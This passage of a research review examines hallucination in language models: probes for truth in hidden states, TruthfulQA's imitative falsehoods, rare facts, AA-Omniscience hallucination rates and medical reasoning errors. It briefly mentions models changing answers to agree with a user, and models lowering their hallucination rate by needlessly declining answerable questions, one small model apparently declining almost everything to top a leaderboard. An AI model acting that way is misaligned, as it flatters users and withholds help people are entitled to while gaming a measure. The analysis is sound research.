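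They also calculated the AUROC using only pairs of answers to the same question, so that recognising difficult questions would not help. On TruthfulQA with Qwen, this reduced HARP's score from 0.78 to 0.68 and LOTUS's from 0.88 to 0.82. Both scores stayed well above 0.5, the level expected by chance, so hidden states contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

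Some of that information may just be the choice of words. Sharma and colleagues trained a separate detector on each layer of Qwen and another on its token embeddings, which reflect only the words. On TruthfulQA, the embedding detector scored 0.82 and the best layer's detector scored 0.88. On TyDiQA, where the model answers from a passage, the scores were 0.77 and 0.89. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that every probe score should be compared with such a floor, the score that simple features of the input already allow. Only the improvement over that floor can show that the network has computed something more. Garg compared the results of four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, with a floor calculated from the input text. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

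Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found an even simpler shortcut in RAGTruth, a collection of faithfulness errors from three kinds of task. In one task, the model described data supplied in JSON, a format for structured records. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to that task, compared with about half in the other two. A rule that labels only the JSON responses as hallucinated, and all of them, has an AUROC of 0.71. A leading detector, ReDeEP, scored 0.73 overall but between 0.40 and 0.64 within each task.

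A detector of unusual inputs would probably also do well on RAGTruth by recognising JSON. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on another dataset, SQuAD, all of them scored close to 0.5.

### Truth directions

If hidden states for true and false statements have different averages, the line from one average to the other is a simple example of a truth direction. A probe can then classify a new statement by its position along that direction. Researchers have disagreed about whether models have one such direction for all subjects or many narrow ones.

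Whether detectors of unfamiliar data find false text depends partly on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions*, probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of nearly zero on negated versions of the same statements, classifying true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked well on negated statements. The early probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth only in sentences without negation.

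In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a wider range of statements with Llama 3.3 70B. The statements covered five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction, where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But they failed, scoring about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user or when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, even though training on one kind of statement doesn't reliably find it.

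In the same study, the hidden states had 8,192 coordinates, but those for true and false statements together varied in effect in fewer than 100 directions. False statements therefore don't seem to occupy a large region of their own. A probe could still separate them from true statements if they lie to one side within those directions.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the separation between true and false statements weakens after superficial changes to their presentation. It concludes that models' signal for truth depends partly on how much a statement resembles their training data. This link with familiarity brings the paper closer to the off-manifold account than other work on probes. It also suggests why familiarity would be a poor way to detect false statements, since a true statement may look less true when oddly worded, and a popular misconception may look more true in its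 usual wording.

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to stop probes from relying on cues such as length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a probe to tell whether the added word was right. Both words appeared equally often after correct and incorrect answers, so neither the answer alone nor the added word alone predicts the label.

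An answer's length and the word "True" or "False" after it can still reveal the label in combination. If 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong, a probe that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones would be right 70% of the time without any information about truth. Non-linear probes can learn such combinations, and they did best in most of the tests.

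The new labels did improve transfer. For Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.77 on new TriviaQA questions but only 0.54 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. The probe with the new labels scored 0.76 and 0.65. Across three small models, the new probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval's questions, this time with the models' own answers, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. Bhandari and colleagues note that the two kinds of probe also used hidden states from different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

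Probes that transfer are good evidence that models encode something related to truth, but not that false answers lie off the data manifold, because the boundary a probe finds can run through a region dense with data.

### How widely the hidden states spread

Sharma and colleagues compared the hidden states of correct and hallucinated responses from Qwen on TyDiQA using the effective rank, which is high when variation is spread evenly over many directions. The effective rank was about twice as high for the hallucinated responses, and still 1.5 to 1.6 times as high when the researchers took one correct and one hallucinated response from each question.

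This resembles the inflated LID that Sobieski and colleagues found in malformed hands, and it favors the off-manifold account more than the other findings do. But a question usually has many more wrong answers than correct ones, so wrong answers might vary in more directions even if each one were ordinary text. The difference in rank was largest at the token embedding layer, which again suggests that variety of wording partly explains it.

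*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures the spread of tokens within a single response by averaging the distance from each token's hidden state to the centre of the response. This average was lower for hallucinated responses. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, the measure detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.74. The two findings are compatible, since a set of wrong answers can be varied while the tokens within each answer are close together.

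The measurement by Ding and colleagues needs no hallucination labels, which removes one way a detector can overfit to a benchmark. However, its reference point is the centre of the response itself, so it doesn't measure how far the response lies from other text.

### What a positive result would need

In a convincing test, researchers would fix the measure of distance before using any labelled hallucinations. They could record hidden states from a large sample of ordinary text, then choose the layer and the formula, and decide whether large or small distances count as suspicious. They would need to make that last decision in advance because, in the results so far, false answers lie further from their questions than correct ones do in HaluEval but closer in TruthfulQA. Likelihood estimates have the same problem, since unfamiliar images can score too high as well as too low.

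The test should compare a model's own right and wrong answers to the same question, matched for topic, style and length. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" make a good pair. A classifier trained on other questions, using only the words of the answers, can check the matching. If it scores well above chance (0.5), the answers still differ in some superficial way.

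Distance from ordinary text would also have to help identify errors that the model's own probabilities miss. Otherwise, it might only be measuring uncertainty. One test is to compare right and wrong answers to which the model assigned the same probability, such as 0.9. If the wrong answers lay further from ordinary text, on subjects that weren't used to design the measure, uncertainty could not explain the difference. If the measure detected only garbled or off-topic answers, that result would support the off-manifold account for those answers but not for fluent falsehoods.

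## What factuality tests show about the causes of error

A factuality test measures how often a model correctly answers questions with known answers. It can't show where an answer lies relative to real text, but the pattern of errors still helps compare explanations of hallucination. If models err mainly on unfamiliar material, they should be reliable on subjects that people write about constantly. Two models with equal knowledge could produce very different numbers of falsehoods if errors come mainly from guessing.

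### Falsehoods that people often write

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguish two reasons why a language model might give a false answer. The first is that it may not have learned its training data well enough. GPT-3, for example, answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123. The correct answer is 152643. The second is that it may have learned a mistake that the data contain. The largest GPT-3 model, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that has a high likelihood under the model's training distribution.

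TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely. The first batch was tested on GPT-3, and 437 questions remained after those it consistently got right were removed. Another 380 were then added without testing. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful, but a claim that is true only within a tradition, such as astrology, is not.

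The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, and a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. The model's answers were both true and informative on 21% of the questions, and the person's on 87%. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

Small models had an unfair advantage because a useless answer can still be true. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered, "You smash a mirror." But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness doesn't help. Lin and colleagues then changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia questions of the same form. The larger models did better on these, and rewording the original questions made little difference, so the form of the questions doesn't explain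 why larger models did worse. The selection of questions that GPT-3 had failed doesn't explain it either, since GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend. However, the researchers did not count how often the falsehoods appeared in the training text. They inferred from the models' behavior that the falsehoods were common there.

The 2021 finding that larger models scored worse is a poor guide to current chatbots, because it came from models that mostly just continued text. Lin and colleagues expected that further training with a goal other than imitating web text would help more than size alone, and telling GPT-3 to be truthful already improved its answers. Several models that soon followed scored better, though still far below the human baseline. They included InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web.

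Scores on the test have also become harder to interpret. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the test's reference answers are wrong or outdated. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (*Judging by the Cover*, 2026) found that a simple classifier could tell the test's correct answers from its incorrect ones using only six surface features. They released a version without the worst-affected answer pairs, and such a classifier does little better than chance on that version.

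*BenchMarker* (2026) reports that 83% of the items in a set labelled TQA, apparently TruthfulQA, could be solved from the answer choices alone. This isn't necessarily a shortcut, because many of the choices are complete statements. A model that knows some medicine can reject "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" without seeing the question. The six-feature classifier is better evidence of a flaw, because its surface features contain no medical knowledge.

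### Why imitative falsehoods count against the off-manifold account

Suppose that of every 100 texts that say what happens when you break a mirror, 60 mention bad luck and 40 mention broken glass. Lin and colleagues had each model write its most probable continuation, so a model that had learned these proportions perfectly would give the false answer every time. A cruder model that put bad luck at 45% and broken glass at 55% would give the true answer, even though it fits the data less closely.

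The off-manifold account predicts the reverse, since a model that fits the data better should stray from them less. The false answer here is also the most typical one, so any density threshold that rejected it would also reject the true answer. Marín's embedding results are consistent with this, since TruthfulQA's false answers tended to be closer to their questions than the true ones. The surface differences that Namjoo and colleagues found may partly explain that result.

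A defender could say that model output should be compared with what well-informed people write, but that again makes truth part of the definition of the manifold.

Imitative falsehoods also fall outside the theorems of Kalai and colleagues, which assume that the training data contain no errors. But these falsehoods fit the broader idea behind the theorems, that a model can produce false statements by learning its data well.

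### Rare facts and model size

Popular misconceptions are errors about familiar subjects. The off-manifold account predicts more errors about obscure subjects, because a model has few examples nearby. The statistical account also predicts more errors there, but bases this on how often the fact itself appears, not on how familiar the subject is. If a footballer featured in thousands of articles but only one gave the player's birthday, the birthday would still count as a fact seen once.

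Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured both obscurity and model size in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from subjects with millions of published works to some with fewer than 50. A program looked up each reference and scored its details. A matching detail earned up to one point, a contradicted one lost a point and one that the program couldn't confirm earned nothing. A reference's score was the weighted average of these points, with a minimum of zero. For example, a reference with the right title and authors, the wrong year, an unconfirmed journal and no identifier would score 0.4.

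For 16 models with known sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average score followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data. Model size and the number of works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models, and 74% to 94% within single families. In straight-line fits, ten times as many works on a topic added about 0.08 to the score, while ten times as many parameters added about 0.22 among the Llama models.

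Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and noise. A network has to store more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap and interfere. Repeating a fact strengthens its signal. Extra parameters give the network more directions, which reduces the interference. If the typical overlap between two facts is 1/√N for N directions, four times as many directions would halve it. They say that their data are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

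The better scores of larger models also fit Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references because they lack the capacity to store real ones. Missing mass alone wouldn't predict that larger models score better, because it depends on the training data, not the size of the network.

The number of works on a subject is only a proxy for how much of the models' training data covered it, and it also reflects how much choice the models had. A model can list the ten most famous works on a subject with millions, but may have to list obscure ones on a subject with 50. The prompt also asked for ten references and no commentary, which discouraged a list of only three with a note that the model could recall no others.

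When a model's training data is open, researchers can count how often an entity appears in it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for several such models, including Pythia-12B. Accuracy rose both with how often an entity appeared and with how often it appeared under the name used in the question. The off-manifold account can explain the effect of the name, since an unusual name makes the question less familiar. But for Pythia-12B, the entity's overall frequency predicted accuracy better, so the amount of training text about the subject seems to have mattered more than how familiar the name was.

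It is harder to count how often a fact appears in training data than how often a name does. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact whenever its subject and object occur in the same sentence, so "She left Australia after a week in Canberra" would count as a mention of the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital. *LMEnt* (2025) links each mention to an entity, which gives a more accurate count. It also finds that models recall frequent facts better, but concludes that frequency alone doesn't determine what they learn and forget. When a fact first appears in training may matter too.

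Errors become more common as facts become rarer, but this doesn't clearly favour either account. Separating the two would require questions about both rare facts about famous subjects and common facts about obscure ones.

### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

Frequency helps explain which facts a model lacks. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures what a model does when it lacks one. The original test had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web. They are told that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

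The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. It leaves out correct answers, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. One gives four wrong answers and declines 36 questions, so its hallucination rate is 4/40, or 10%. The other gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16, so its rate is 24/40, or 60%.

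Hallucination rates differ widely between real models. Jackson and colleagues found rates of 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. For the newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists a rate of 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

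A high hallucination rate doesn't mean that most answers are wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from published scores, as are the hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's rate could be off by about six points because of rounding. Fable's scores come from the newer version of the test, from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

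| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Questions answered wrongly | Correct share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 49% | 31% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 87% |

Fable's rate is more than twice Haiku's, but Fable gives about half as many wrong answers because there are far fewer questions it can't answer. Haiku's rate is less than a third of GPT-5's, but when Haiku answers, it is right about as rarely as GPT-5 is.

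Developers' own figures can differ widely from benchmark results. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. On AA-Omniscience the model's rate was 51%. Such different figures can both be accurate if they measure different things. A model that answers 96% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest is wrong 2% of the time, but has a hallucination rate of 50% by the formula above.

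### Answering policy and its causes

The spread in hallucination rates between models points to their answering policy, meaning how readily they answer when they lack the fact. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered equally many questions correctly, but on the rest GPT-5 more often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis recorded a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. Learning more facts can't explain most of that fall, so something in the newer model's training or design must have made it decline more often.

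We would expect this if, as the guessing account holds, ordinary scoring rewards guesses. But the test can't show why a particular model guesses, because the same wrong answer gets the same mark whatever its cause. One model may answer despite internal signals of doubt, because training rewarded it for trying. Another may have no such signals and be wrongly certain. A third may be worse at following the instruction to abstain.

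A model can also get a low rate by declining too many questions. In the example of 100 questions, suppose the model with 24 wrong answers also declines 20 questions that it could have answered correctly. It still makes 24 errors, but its rate falls from 60% to 40% because the unnecessary refusals are added to the denominator. A program that declined everything would have a rate of zero. On an earlier leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, ranked first with a rate of 1%. A model of that size can't answer many questions correctly, so it presumably declined almost everything.

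The results don't exclude the off-manifold account either. Its defenders could say that Gemini 4 Argon is better at detecting when a question is far from familiar data, and declines to answer in those cases. The main difference between the models would still be the decision whether to answer, with distance from familiar data as one possible basis for it.

### Reasoning errors in medicine

A model can also have all the relevant facts and draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. Asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones,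 with a median of 51.3% of responses free of hallucinations, compared with 76.6%.

The audit's figure depends on what the study counted as hallucination. Its definition includes logical inconsistency, which a test of short factual answers would hardly ever detect. Some of its tasks also supplied the facts, including one that gave the model a published case report and asked it to put the events in order. Few errors on that task could come from missing medical knowledge, and many would be faithfulness errors. One annotator objected to a timeline that left out the patient's gastric bypass, which was essential to the diagnosis.

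Clinicians also disagreed about how to classify the errors. Seven annotators examined answers about 20 case reports, and their average agreement on the type of hallucination was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A later review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, advises caution about the finding because it comes from one study and one dataset.

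*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) independently supports the distinction between errors of knowledge and errors of reasoning. It tested models on reasoning tasks and separately on the knowledge that each task required. Average accuracy was 0.918 on the knowledge questions but 0.25 on the reasoning tasks. One typical mistake was to treat the size of an observed effect as proof that a treatment caused it. The models also tended to repeat the same mistake when asked again, so making them abstain whenever two answers disagree would catch few of these errors.

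Missing mass doesn't explain these errors, because the models had the facts. The errors may still be compatible with the off-manifold account, if an unusual combination of familiar facts produces unfamiliar hidden states in a model. Neither study examined hidden states or compared the wrong conclusions with real medical text.

Every test in this section has the same limitation, because they all label answers as true or false and none measures distance from the data. For example, the correct answer to an AA-Omniscience question about the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. Answers of 28.0 and "purple" would count equally towards the hallucination rate, although only "purple" is the wrong kind of answer. For models with public training text, such as Pythia, researchers could at least count how often TruthfulQA's false answers occur in that text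 and check whether the models repeat the common ones more than the rare ones.
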